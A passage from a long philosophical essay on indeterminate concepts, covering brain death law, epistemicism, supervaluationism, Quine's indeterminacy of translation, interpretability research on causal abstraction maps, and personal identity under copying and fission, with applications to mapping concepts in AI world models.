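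The committee relied on the factual claim that patients with these signs do not recover. But doctors could have accepted this and still called the patients hopelessly ill rather than dead. The committee gave two practical reasons for calling them dead. Keeping them on machines was a burden to families, hospitals and other patients who needed the beds, and outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

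American states then passed differing laws, according to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*. In 1981, a commission that drafts model laws for the states produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act to replace them. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have.

This left a new gap, though it seems precise. According to The Hastings Center, about half of the patients whom doctors diagnose as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how concentrated their urine is. The act tells doctors to follow accepted medical standards, which classify these patients as dead, but it also requires the loss of *all* functions of the entire brain. The two requirements agreed in the clear cases people had considered, but they conflict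 for these patients.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the act. According to Scientific American, it invited more than 100 experts to take part. One draft would have replaced the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma and the permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. That would have made the law fit what doctors already did. A Catholic bioethics centre and the US bishops' conference objected that the draft would replace whole brain death with partial brain death (NCBC and USCCB, 2023).

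The draft also changed "irreversible" to "permanent". In this debate, an irreversible loss is usually one that nobody could undo, while a permanent loss is one that will not be undone, perhaps because nobody will try. Both words apply when a body has been cold for a day. But a few minutes after a heart stops, when doctors could restart it but have agreed not to, the loss can be permanent without being irreversible.

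Some participants wanted more radical changes. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes a proposal to state that the tests measure only neurological function and do not establish biological death. Some legal scholars had already suggested calling brain death a legal fiction, a rule that treats patients as dead because the law needs a clear line. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) reports that the commission paused its work in 2023 because the participants could not reach a consensus.

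More medical knowledge would not have ended this dispute, because people on every side could agree about what the hypothalamus was doing and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. Some of them would deny that the concept was ever unsettled. A bishop may believe that a patient with a partly working brain is plainly alive, and a neurologist may believe that death has always been the loss of brain function. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, the result of a European conference, similarly defines death as the permanent absence of brain function and treats the loss of circulation to the brain as one way of establishing it. On that view, "dead" has a single best extension, and the American act is wrong to divide it in two.

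### Changing the subject and serving the people who decide

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one may change the subject instead of answering the question. Suppose a mother asks whether her son, who is on a ventilator, is dead. The doctor says yes, because her son meets the legal standard for death. If she wanted to know whether anything of her son remains, the doctor's reply may be true without answering her question.

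The objection is strongest when people conceal the decision. A doctor or an AI could tell the mother that her son will never wake or breathe again, that a small part of his brain still regulates his hormones, and that doctors treat patients in this condition as dead. She may disagree with the last part, but nobody has replaced her question without telling her. The proposal to call brain death a legal fiction has the same advantage, because the term makes clear that lawmakers chose where to draw the line between life and death.

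Arbital's article also suggests imagining what people would think if they had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had encouraged them to panic. This check helps with heat, because people who had always known about moving particles would probably still enjoy warm summers. It is less useful for death. Whether doctors treated brain-dead patients as dead or as alive, children who grew up with that practice would probably find it natural.

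A decision can also serve whoever makes it. The Harvard committee openly mentioned transplants, and a society for organ transplantation organised the European conference. The conference's definition, which is based on the brain, would resolve a difficulty for surgeons who restart circulation in part of a donor's body after death has been declared. If death is the permanent end of circulation, restarting it casts doubt on the declaration. This is a good reason to let other people examine the choice, though it doesn't make the definition wrong, and the patients who receive the organs have interests too. In a survey that NYU Langone reported, patient advocacy groups wanted doctors to obtain the family's consent before stopping a ventilator after a declaration of death, and medical organisations opposed this.

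The same risk exists for AI. A company that sold travel by scanning and rebuilding its customers would clearly benefit from an AI that used the memory rule to judge who survives. *Constituting What Counts* proposes that people should fix which objects exist in a situation, while machines work out the events that involve those objects. It gives people this role because they are accountable, not because machines are unable to do it. This would stop an AI from settling the matter alone, but it leaves open which people should decide, so the decision could still fall to the company's managers.

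One solution is to let the criteria for a concept vary from person to person. In New Jersey, a person with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to use the older standard based on the heart and lungs. This respects more people's views, but one patient can be legally dead while another in the same condition is legally alive. Lawmakers could also decide separately when doctors may stop treatment, when surgeons may remove organs and when heirs may inherit, so that fewer decisions depend on the definition of "dead".

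Postponing the choice also causes problems. Ariane Lewis of NYU Langone pointed out that after the commission paused its work, it remained unclear which tests the law requires before doctors declare someone brain dead. Doctors still have to either switch off the ventilator or leave it on.

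## Two views on which the distinction collapses

People who disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator is dead often agree that the question has a right answer. The philosopher Timothy Williamson agrees, and his book *Vagueness* (1994) defends epistemicism, the view that every meaningful concept has a sharp boundary, even though people can't know where it is. If Williamson is right, no concept is indeterminate, and whenever a concept map gives no answer, it has missed an answer that exists.

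W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) challenges the other half of the distinction, the idea of a failed translation. Quine argues that rival translations can fit all possible evidence, and that no further fact then determines which is right. If so, a translation that fits all possible evidence can't be a failed one.

### The argument for a hidden boundary

A carpenter replaces the 100 pieces of a chair one at a time. If the chair is the same one with no new pieces and a different one with 100, classical logic implies that there is a last number of new pieces at which it is still the same chair. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing one more piece never makes it a different chair, but applying that rule 100 times implies that the chair at the end is the same one after all. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites paradox.

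Most people would still say that there is no such number. Williamson replies with an argument that no statement can fall between true and false, which Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, examines in order to oppose it. Let P be the statement that this is still the same chair. The argument needs two principles that sound too obvious to deny:

- "P" is true if and only if P.
- "P" is false if and only if not P.

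Suppose "P" is neither true nor false. Since "P" isn't true, the first principle gives not-P. Since "P" isn't false, the second gives not not-P. These contradict each other, so the supposition must be wrong.

The argument doesn't depend on chairs, so it should apply equally to "Ana is in the room" when the room contains her copy. But it assumes that the sentence expresses a single claim. Someone could reply that after the copying it expresses two, one about her body and one about her memories, each with its own answer.

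Others reject the principles. If "true" means "settled as true", then for an unsettled P it is false that "P" is true, while P itself is unsettled, so the two are not equivalent. This blocks the contradiction but conflicts with ordinary speech, in which "it's true that it's raining" and "it's raining" are interchangeable.

According to Wright's *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a case is borderline if two people can give opposite verdicts without either doing anything wrong. This fits how people treat a half-replaced chair. Williamson has to say that one of the two is mistaken, although nobody can find out which. Wright opposes him without placing borderline cases in a gap between true and false.

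### Why nobody can find the boundary

Williamson explains people's ignorance by arguing that a person who is right, but could easily have been wrong, doesn't know. Someone who looks around a stadium and guesses that exactly 20,312 people are there might be right, but she would have made the same guess if one more person had come. She can know that there are more than 15,000 people there, because that claim leaves a margin for error.

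This explanation has to be changed for the chair, because the carpenter has counted the pieces. If a chair with 47 new pieces is the same chair, that couldn't easily have been otherwise, but the meaning of "same chair" could have been different. As *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes it, Williamson's view is that a language has one correct sharp interpretation, fixed by how people use words.

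People use words in messy ways, so a small change in usage could move a word's boundary. Suppose a chair remains the same chair with up to 47 new pieces and becomes a different one at 48. If people had spoken slightly differently, the limit might have been 46. A speaker who couldn't detect that change would still have said "same chair" at 47, but that would have been false. So a speaker who correctly says "same chair" at 47 is right partly by luck.

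Let Sₙ be the statement that the chair with n new pieces is the same chair. Under the margin-for-error principle, someone can know Sₙ only if Sₙ₊₁ is true. In the example, S₄₇ is true and S₄₈ is false, so nobody knows S₄₇. By the same reasoning in the other direction, nobody knows that S₄₈ is false. With a margin of ten pieces instead of one, nobody could know the answer for any number from 38 to 57. Studying how people talk wouldn't remove the problem, since a researcher would also need to know exactly how that usage determines the boundary.

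In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) accept sharp boundaries for most of the paper but find Williamson's explanation of why they are hidden unsatisfactory. His explanation relies on the requirement that a person who knows something could not easily have used the same words to say something false, and they challenge how he uses that requirement. Hidden boundaries could still exist if their criticism is right, but epistemicism is much harder to believe without a good explanation of why the boundaries are hidden.

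It is also unclear how a word's use could select one boundary in every case. Williamson suggests that a statement is false by default when use favours neither side. That default would make "the woman in the room is Ana" false, but it would also make "the woman in the room is someone other than Ana" false.

Robert Brandom's example of the imaginary number i is even harder for the epistemicist. Mathematicians introduce i as a square root of −1, but −i is also a square root of −1, and swapping the two throughout arithmetic leaves every true equation true. An epistemicist who thinks "i" refers to exactly one of them must say there is an unknowable fact about which one, but it is easier to believe that there is no such fact.

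The argument from logic is strongest for concepts like "same chair", where we can at least imagine that millions of conversations together determine an exact number. It is weaker for competing extensions, where past use may not favour either rule.

### Statements that are true on every candidate

Supervaluationism is the main rival view that keeps most of classical logic. In *Vagueness, truth and logic*, Fine (1975) considers all the ways of making a vague concept precise that respect its clear cases and its connections with other concepts. A statement is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if false on all of them, and otherwise unsettled.

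Suppose "same chair" has just three admissible boundaries, at 30, 50 and 70 new pieces. On each, the chair becomes a different one only when it has more than that many new pieces.

| Statement | Boundary at 30 | Boundary at 50 | Boundary at 70 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the same chair with 10 new pieces. | True | True | True | True |
| It is the same chair with 40 new pieces. | False | True | True | Unsettled |
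| It is the same chair with 60 new pieces. | False | False | True | Unsettled |
| It is the same chair with 90 new pieces. | False | False | False | False |
| With 40 new pieces, it either is or isn't the same chair. | True | True | True | True |
| It is the same chair with 40 new pieces but not with 60. | False | True | False | Unsettled |
| It is the same chair with 60 new pieces but not with 40. | False | False | False | False |

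The last two rows show why Fine rejects the simpler idea of adding a third value, "unsettled", to the ordinary truth tables. Both statements join two unsettled claims with "but", which works like "and" here. In a truth table, the value of the whole depends only on the values of the parts, so both statements would have to get the same value. Yet we can see that the last statement is absurd without knowing where the boundary is. Fine calls such logical ties between borderline claims penumbral connections.

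An epistemicist could use the same table but would say that one of the three columns is correct and nobody knows which. An epistemicist with equal confidence in each column would give a probability of 2/3 to the claim that the chair with 40 new pieces is the same chair, and zero to the last row. A supervaluationist would say that no column is the correct one. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* notes that Williamson designed a formal framework for vagueness that both sides could use. An AI could therefore keep the same list of candidates and get the same pattern of agreement whichever side is right.

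Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence of its own. Every column has a last number at which it is the same chair, so it is determinately true that there is such a number, even though no particular number is determinately the last. The view was meant to avoid hidden boundaries, but it implies, as Williamson's view does, that there is a boundary. The word "admissible" is also vague. If 30 is an admissible boundary, it is hard to see why 29 should not be.

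Fine has since proposed a different approach, which treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases and not merely of a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes his 2020 work as a challenge to the logical possibility of a borderline case. On that approach, it could be a mistake to ask whether the concept is unsettled for one half-replaced chair, because the question would make sense only for the whole series from 0 to 100.

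### Quine's rival translation manuals

Quine imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. To understand the answers, the linguist has to work out which word means "yes". If people answer either "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat their own statements back to them, and the word they usually reply with is probably "yes".

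With enough testing, the linguist may become confident that these people agree to "Gavagai?" exactly when English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?". But this only matches one whole sentence with another, without showing what the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to parts still attached to a rabbit, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since a person who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

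The linguist can't settle the translation by asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?", because the words for "same" and "is" need translating too. The encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman* gives the example of a sentence that one linguist translates as "Is this the same rabbit as that?" and another as "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" Both questions get the same answer in every situation. As long as each linguist adjusts the rest of their translations to match, two complete translation manuals can fit everything the speakers would ever say.

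Quine thinks there is no fact about which translation manual is right, so a linguist who can't choose between them isn't ignorant of anything. He later called this point about words the less controversial one. In a passage from *Pursuit of Truth* quoted by EncycloSearch, he says the serious thesis is about whole sentences, which rival manuals may translate in ways that no adjustment within the sentence can reconcile.

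An engineer who builds a concept map for an AI is in a similar position to the linguist. On one map, a variable in the AI's world model might stand for the diamond, and on another it might stand for the diamond's present stage. Both maps give the same answer when the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault, so the owners lose nothing if there is no fact about which map is correct.

Even on Quine's view, a map that identifies a wax figure as Ana is wrong. It conflicts with the evidence, because people who walked up to the figure would say that it wasn't Ana. His rival manuals also differ from competing extensions. The rabbit manuals never lead to a different "yes" or "no", whereas the body rule and the memory rule do as soon as someone copies Ana.

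### Replies to Quine

Quine's student Donald Davidson held that an interpreter should try to make a speaker's beliefs come out mostly true and reasonable. According to Philopedia's *Indeterminacy of Translation*, this principle of charity might pick out a single best interpretation or at least rule out most of the alternatives. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* says that rival interpretations remain even on Davidson's approach. The rabbit example supports this, because a belief about a rabbit and the matching belief about a rabbit stage are true in the same situations, so charity gives no reason to prefer either.

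In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans looked at how words combine. Suppose "gavagai" meant "attached rabbit part" and another word meant "white". Speakers shown a brown rabbit with one white foot should then agree that there is a white gavagai. If they disagree, a defender of the rabbit-part manual can translate the colour word as "part of a white animal", but the word would then need a different translation for snow or paper. A simpler manual better explains how speakers understand combinations they have never heard before. This is a strong reply if such explanations are evidence about meaning, but Quine would say that they only make a manual more convenient.

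Thomas Kuhn thought that most or all of Quine's arguments could equally well support nearly the opposite conclusion, that two languages sometimes have no adequate translation between them. When one scientific theory replaces another, some statements of the old theory can't be expressed in the language of the new one. A concept map from an AI's advanced physics to everyday terms could fail in the same way.

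Another reply is that Quine allows too little evidence, because he considers only what speakers do and say in response to what they sense. If facts about their minds also count, the linguist has a reason to prefer "rabbit" when a speaker mentally tracks whole rabbits. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents is a reply of this kind, since it gives conditions under which one model's internal variables must determine another's. The idea is especially attractive for AI because engineers can record and alter everything inside a neural network. But this access helps only if it rules out most of the rival maps.

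### Field on Newton's "mass"

Hartry Field offered a middle way in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example is the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity has two quantities that could be what they were talking about. Rest mass (also called proper mass) doesn't change when an object moves. Relativistic mass is rest mass multiplied by

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

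where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% larger.

Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. He also believed that an object's mass stays the same at any speed, which is true only of rest mass. Field thought that nothing about Newton's use of the word "mass" made one belief count for more than the other. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the view, there is no determinate fact about which quantity the word referred to, and we should say that it partially referred to both. Field called this partial denotation.

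Field then treats sentences much as Fine does. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true because it is true of both quantities. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass stays the same at any speed" are neither true nor false, because each is true of only one of the quantities. But joining these two sentences with "and" produces a false sentence, because neither quantity makes both parts true. Smith and Brogaard describe the same method for other cases of vague reference, such as a name whose exact bearer nobody has specified. Often the truth of a sentence doesn't depend on how the reference is made precise.

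This allows for both kinds of failure. If an AI reported that the Sun has less mass than the Earth, it would have translated Newton's word badly, whichever quantity he meant. But an AI that was certain whether a fast electron has the same "mass" as it had at rest would be choosing between the two quantities for him. It could answer completely by reporting both.

*The Newtonian Limit* disagrees with Field about "mass". It argues that mass in special relativity is a property of the object that has the same value in every frame of reference, so "mass" kept one reference through the change of theory. That is a natural way to speak now, but someone who agrees with Field could reply that later physicists chose this usage, just as people chose to extend "jade" to jadeite, and that their choice doesn't show what Newton's word referred to.

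This example doesn't show that every old scientific term was split in this way. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) agrees that nothing seems to decide which parts of a theory help define its terms, but thinks this imprecision is usually harmless because it doesn't normally leave open what a term refers to. On this view, "mass" is an exception.

### When almost any map fits

Research on neural networks has tested whether looking inside a system rules out rival maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, the theory that a good map must give the right results when someone deliberately changes a variable. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it performs if there are no restrictions on the map.

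One of their tasks uses two pairs of objects. The network should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair does, then compares the results. To find these steps in a network, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites each layer's activity as a new set of variables. They choose some of these variables to stand for "the left pair matches".

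They then run the network on two inputs. Suppose in the first input the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the second input, the left pair doesn't match. They copy the "left pair matches" variables from the second run into the first. Now neither pair should count as matching, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". The map's score is how often the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

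The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends, as with pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
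- The network gives correct answers on the task.

The activity in any layer then identifies the input. A complicated enough map can use that activity to calculate what the algorithm would compute and store the result in a chosen variable. If someone changes the variable, the map can convert the change into whatever activity makes the network produce the algorithm's new answer. The algorithm is in the map, and the network supplies little more than a record of the input and a way to produce outputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular examples without capturing a pattern that extends to others.

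Their experiments show that the problem occurs with real maps as well as imaginary ones. In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate results. But more flexible, non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

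The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. No map matched it much more than 50% of the time. Further tests suggested that the network contained the necessary information but that the maps weren't powerful enough to use it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana" as the next word. Only the larger models learned to do this, yet non-linear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before training began and throughout it. These results go beyond the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the network can do the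 task.

The maps failed one important test, scoring poorly on sentences whose names were entirely different from those used in training.

An engineer who searches for a concept map and finds none therefore has little evidence that the human concept is indeterminate. The engineer may have searched only among linear maps. If every map were allowed, a search might nearly always succeed in principle, but success would be equally uninformative, because the engineer might be able to match the same AI to both the body rule and the memory rule for "Ana".

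### Which maps should count

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this result to an older debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that claims that a physical system runs a particular program become trivial if any map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that people can find in it using some map, since the map gives them real control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such map is a good explanation.

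A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child really compares pairs of shapes and faces by asking whether each pair matches, the child should also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. The maps that failed on new names don't support this kind of prediction. Predictions can expose an overfitted map, but we can't use them to decide between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", because Quine's rival manuals make the same predictions about everything speakers would say.

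Researchers could instead allow only simple maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that this isn't enough. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it connects to nothing later in the model, so it can't affect the output. A simple map can still combine this neuron with a separate direction in the model's activity that makes verbs singular or plural. Someone who intervened on the combined variable would wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

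They found such "parasite features" in real models too. In one test, a map seemed to locate the step in which Llama 3.1, a language model, carries the one when adding two-digit numbers. Using the map to change the carry could turn the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. But when the researchers removed the part of the model's activity that the map used, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently didn't need that part to add, although Sutter and colleagues caution that models can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove.

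Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, the standard choice in this research, and they proved that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under every matching intervention does not necessarily show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one.

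### What each view implies for a detector

If epistemicism is true, there are no indeterminate concepts to detect. A detector built to find them could still flag cases so close to a boundary that nobody can know the answer, which would be useful to engineers. But it would be wrong to explain those flags by saying that the concept is unsettled. A confident "yes" about a chair with 45 new pieces might even be correct.

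Supervaluationism suggests a more definite procedure, which is to apply every admissible candidate rule and compare the answers. Under both the body rule and the memory rule, the wax figure isn't Ana, so a map that outputs "yes" has failed. The two rules give different answers for the copy, so the detector reports that the concept is unsettled. As in concept extrapolation, the result depends on the list of candidates. The copy will look like a clear case if the engineers leave out the memory rule, and the wax figure will look unsettled if they include a rule based on the shape of the face.

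On Quine's view, a detector can look only for conflicts between a map and the evidence, which includes everything people would say about a case. It should ignore differences between maps that would never change an answer. A detector that compared the maps' internal variables might raise an alarm just because one map refers to diamonds and another to stages of diamonds. Where the evidence favours no answer, Quine would see no point in asking whether the map has missed a hidden answer.

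Field's account implies that the detector should assess each sentence separately. If it marked the word "mass" as unreliable, it would reject the true statement that the Sun has more mass than the Earth, along with the unsettled statements about fast electrons.

Whichever view is right, engineers who report finding a map, or failing to find one, need to say which kinds of map they allowed. They can also run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is no evidence that the AI has the concept.

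## Whether personal identity is unsettled when people are copied

A detector that applies the body rule and the memory rule to Ana's copy gets a different answer from each. This doesn't show that the concept is unsettled unless both rules are serious candidates for what people mean when they call someone Ana. Many philosophers think that one of the rules is wrong, and some reject both. A standard test for such rules is fission, a case in which two equally good successors continue one person.

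### Dividing one person into two

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one hemisphere of the patient's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, which is largely responsible for memory and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* starts from this operation and reaches fission in a few steps, which we can apply to Ana:

1. Surgeons destroy one hemisphere of Ana's cerebrum. The woman who wakes up has Ana's memories and character, and few people would doubt that she is Ana.
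2. Surgeons instead move Ana's whole cerebrum into another body with an empty head. The woman who wakes up remembers Ana's life. If psychology determines who is who, she is Ana.
3. Surgeons destroy one hemisphere and transplant the other. By the same reasoning, the recipient is Ana.
4. Surgeons transplant both hemispheres, each into a different body. Two women wake up, Lefty and Righty, and both remember Ana's life.

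Lefty and Righty each have everything that made the recipient Ana in step 3. But if each of them is Ana, then Lefty is Righty, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. That seems false, since Lefty can catch a cold while Righty stays well. Any reason for choosing Lefty alone is an equally good reason for choosing Righty. The only answer left is that neither is Ana, so Ana no longer exists, although either transplant alone would have saved her.

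The memory rule has the same problem when a machine copies Ana. If anyone with Ana's memories is Ana, the woman in Paris and the woman in the room are both Ana, so they are one person. Anyone who finds this absurd has to change the rule.

The most common change is to add that Ana survives only if exactly one person continues her psychology. This non-branching view avoids the contradiction but has strange results. If surgeons transplant one hemisphere and leave the other in place, Ana dies. If copying the information in a brain is enough to continue someone's psychology, the machine that scanned Ana in Paris ended her life by building a second woman in another city, even though the scan didn't injure her.

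David Lewis proposed instead that Lefty and Righty were two people all along. On his view, a person consists of temporal parts, or stages. Lefty and Righty shared all their stages before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Nobody noticed that there were two of them, just as a pedestrian crossing the shared stretch would say she had crossed one road. This view also avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of people in Ana's chair this morning depend on what surgeons do this afternoon.

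Philosophers who think that people are living organisms say that in step 2 Ana stays behind without a cerebrum, and the recipient gets a new organ, as in a liver transplant. This view gives an answer about transplants, but organisms can also divide. Merricks, in *There are no Criteria of Identity Over Time*, gives the example of an amoeba that splits into two, each of which is continuous in space and time with the original.

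Merricks rejects the search for criteria. On this view, continuity of body or mind is evidence that someone has survived, but it doesn't guarantee survival and may not be necessary for it. Others believe that each person has, or is, an immaterial soul. Ana could then be Lefty and not Righty because of a fact that no brain scan would reveal.

| View | Surgeons transplant both hemispheres | A machine copies Ana and leaves her unharmed | A machine takes Ana apart and builds a copy |
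|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is an organism. | She stays behind without a cerebrum. | She is only the woman in Paris. | She dies. |
| Ana survives if exactly one person continues her psychology. | She ceases to exist. | She ceases to exist. | She survives. |
| Lewis's shared stages | Two people who shared a past separate. | Two people who shared a past separate. | She survives. |
| Ana is a soul. | She is whichever woman has her soul, if either does. | She is whichever woman has her soul, if either does. | She survives only if her soul goes to the copy. |

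The second and third rows assume that copied information can continue a person's psychology. Philosophers who accept a psychological view disagree about whether it can. If it can't, Ana stays in Paris when the machine copies her and dies when the machine takes her apart.

### Parfit's empty questions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a case almost exactly like Ana's. A scanner records his body on Earth without destroying it, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. Parfit will die within days, but the replica will live for another forty years. Parfit is best known for arguing that some questions about identity have no answer, but he gives a definite answer here. He can talk to the replica, and when he pinches himself the replica feels nothing, so "it seems clear that he is not me".

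By contrast, he calls a question empty if its possible answers are only different descriptions of the same outcome, so that people could know everything that happened and still not know which answer to give. In his example, a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Someone may ask whether it is the same club or a new one just like it. Even if the members couldn't answer, they would not be missing any fact about what happened.

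Parfit argues that questions about people can be empty too, using a range of imaginary operations that he calls the combined spectrum. Each operation replaces a different proportion of Ana's cells, from none to all, with new ones that make her body and mind more like those of the film star Greta Garbo. If surgeons replace none, the woman on the table is still Ana. If they replace all of them, the woman has a body and apparent memories like Garbo's, and nothing of Ana is left.

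As with the carpenter's chair, anyone who thinks there is always an answer has to accept a sharp boundary, where a few more cells make the difference between Ana's life and her death. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He concludes that in the middle of the range, Ana could know exactly what would happen to her and still have no answer to the question "Will I die?"

The spectrum is harder to handle than a gradual change to the body alone, which a defender of the memory rule can ignore. Here the body and the memories change together, so both rules have borderline cases in the middle. Only a fact separate from the body and the memories, such as the presence of a soul, could draw a sharp line that doesn't depend on exactly how people use the word "same".

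Parfit's conclusion rests on reductionism, the view that facts about who survives consist in facts about brains, bodies and experiences. But reductionism alone doesn't make a question empty. Legal adulthood, for example, consists only in a date of birth and a law, yet it begins at an exact moment. Someone who thinks a question about Ana is empty also needs to show that nothing in people's concept of a person picks out one answer.

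Fission also differs from the spectrum. Lefty has everything that would normally make someone Ana, so she isn't partly Ana in the way that a woman with half of Ana's cells might be. Parfit thought that "Ana survives as both" and "Ana survives as neither" describe the same outcome, but he still considered "neither" the best description. So a person can think a question is empty and still recommend an answer, as lawmakers did with death.

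### One experiment in two descriptions

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1970) showed how easily people's views about survival can change. In a version of his thought experiment, Ana's memories and character are about to move to Beth's body, and Beth's to Ana's. Afterwards, someone will torture the woman in Ana's old body. If Ana imagines waking up in Beth's body, she may feel relieved to have escaped the torture.

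Now suppose that someone tells Ana only that she will be tortured tomorrow, and she is frightened. He adds that she will first forget this conversation, then that she will lose all her other memories, and finally that she will receive false memories that match another woman's life. None of this is likely to comfort her, because she still seems to face torture, with some mental disturbance beforehand.

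The same things happen to Ana's body in both descriptions. The memory rule fits her relief, and the body rule fits her fear. Williams thought the fear was the stronger reaction and that it favoured the body. One could object that the second description misleads Ana by calling the tortured woman "you" throughout, which assumes the point in dispute. But the first has a similar fault, because it invites her to imagine waking up in Beth's body.

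### Sider's argument for two equally good candidates

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, turns this conflict into an argument that neither rule is correct to the exclusion of the other. It has five premises:

1. Talk about people who persist through time has candidate meanings that correspond to the body rule and to the memory rule.
2. Neither candidate fits the way people talk better than the other.
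3. Neither candidate is more natural, in the sense of matching a deeper division in the world.
4. No third candidate does as well as these two on fit and naturalness combined.
5. Fit and naturalness together determine what words mean.

If all five are true, nothing makes "the same person" mean one candidate and not the other, so there is no fact about which rule is right.

According to the fifth premise, as in Kripke and Putnam's view of "water", what a word means depends partly on what the world is like. Sider thinks that if a community confused gold with fool's gold and called both "gold", their word would probably still mean gold, especially if they rarely encountered fool's gold. To show that a word's meaning is unsettled, one has to rule out that the world settles it in this way.

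For the second premise, Sider relies partly on ordinary speech. When a grandfather dies, his family may say that Grandpa is gone, and then say at the funeral that Grandpa is in the casket. Asked which statement is literally true, people tend to say that in a sense it is Grandpa and in a sense it isn't. Friends of a man whom a cult has brainwashed may say that he isn't the same person any more. A philosophy teacher can make students take this back by asking whether the man was ever a boy, but Sider suspects that the question may only push them into using the body rule for a while. People change their minds in the same way about Williams's thought experiment.

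The third premise depends on physicalism. If physics describes the deepest divisions in the world, both kinds of continuity are complicated arrangements of physical things, and neither looks much simpler than the other. Sider compares calling one of them more natural to calling Victorian houses a more natural kind than Tudor ones. The theory of natural latents leaves a similar choice open, since Ana's pattern and Ana's body might both be natural latents.

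A third candidate is the rule that Ana survives if either her body or her psychology continues. This agrees with every judgement that somebody survives, but it conflicts with judgements that somebody doesn't. After hearing Williams's frightening description, people may think both that Ana will be the tortured woman and that she won't be the woman in Beth's body. The rule is also slightly less natural, because it joins two different conditions.

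The first premise is the most open to challenge. Sider believes, like Lewis, that things have temporal parts. On this view, one series of stages follows Ana's body and another follows her psychology. Both series exist, and the dispute is only over which one the name "Ana" refers to. Several other theories of what exists also include both candidates, including one on which two distinct things can be in the same place, as some people think a statue and its clay are.

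But if people have no temporal parts and two things can never be in the same place, there is exactly one person-shaped thing in Ana's chair. We can point to it and ask whether it would still exist after losing all its memories, and the question may have an answer even if nobody can discover it. The same is true if Ana is a soul. Sider accepts that the argument fails on these views. He also thinks that disputes about what exists have right answers, because "exists" has only one candidate meaning. So his conclusion about Ana depends on a metaphysical question that he considers factual and very hard.

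Having several candidates creates a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection to psychological views that the organism in Ana's chair seems able to think. If Ana is something other than the organism, two thinkers are sitting there, and it's hard to see how either could know which one she is. Cleeveley (2024) accepts that there are two thinkers and argues that "I" is ambiguous between them, so a speaker would survive teleportation in one sense and not in another. On that account, "Will I survive?" has two answers, and an AI could give both.

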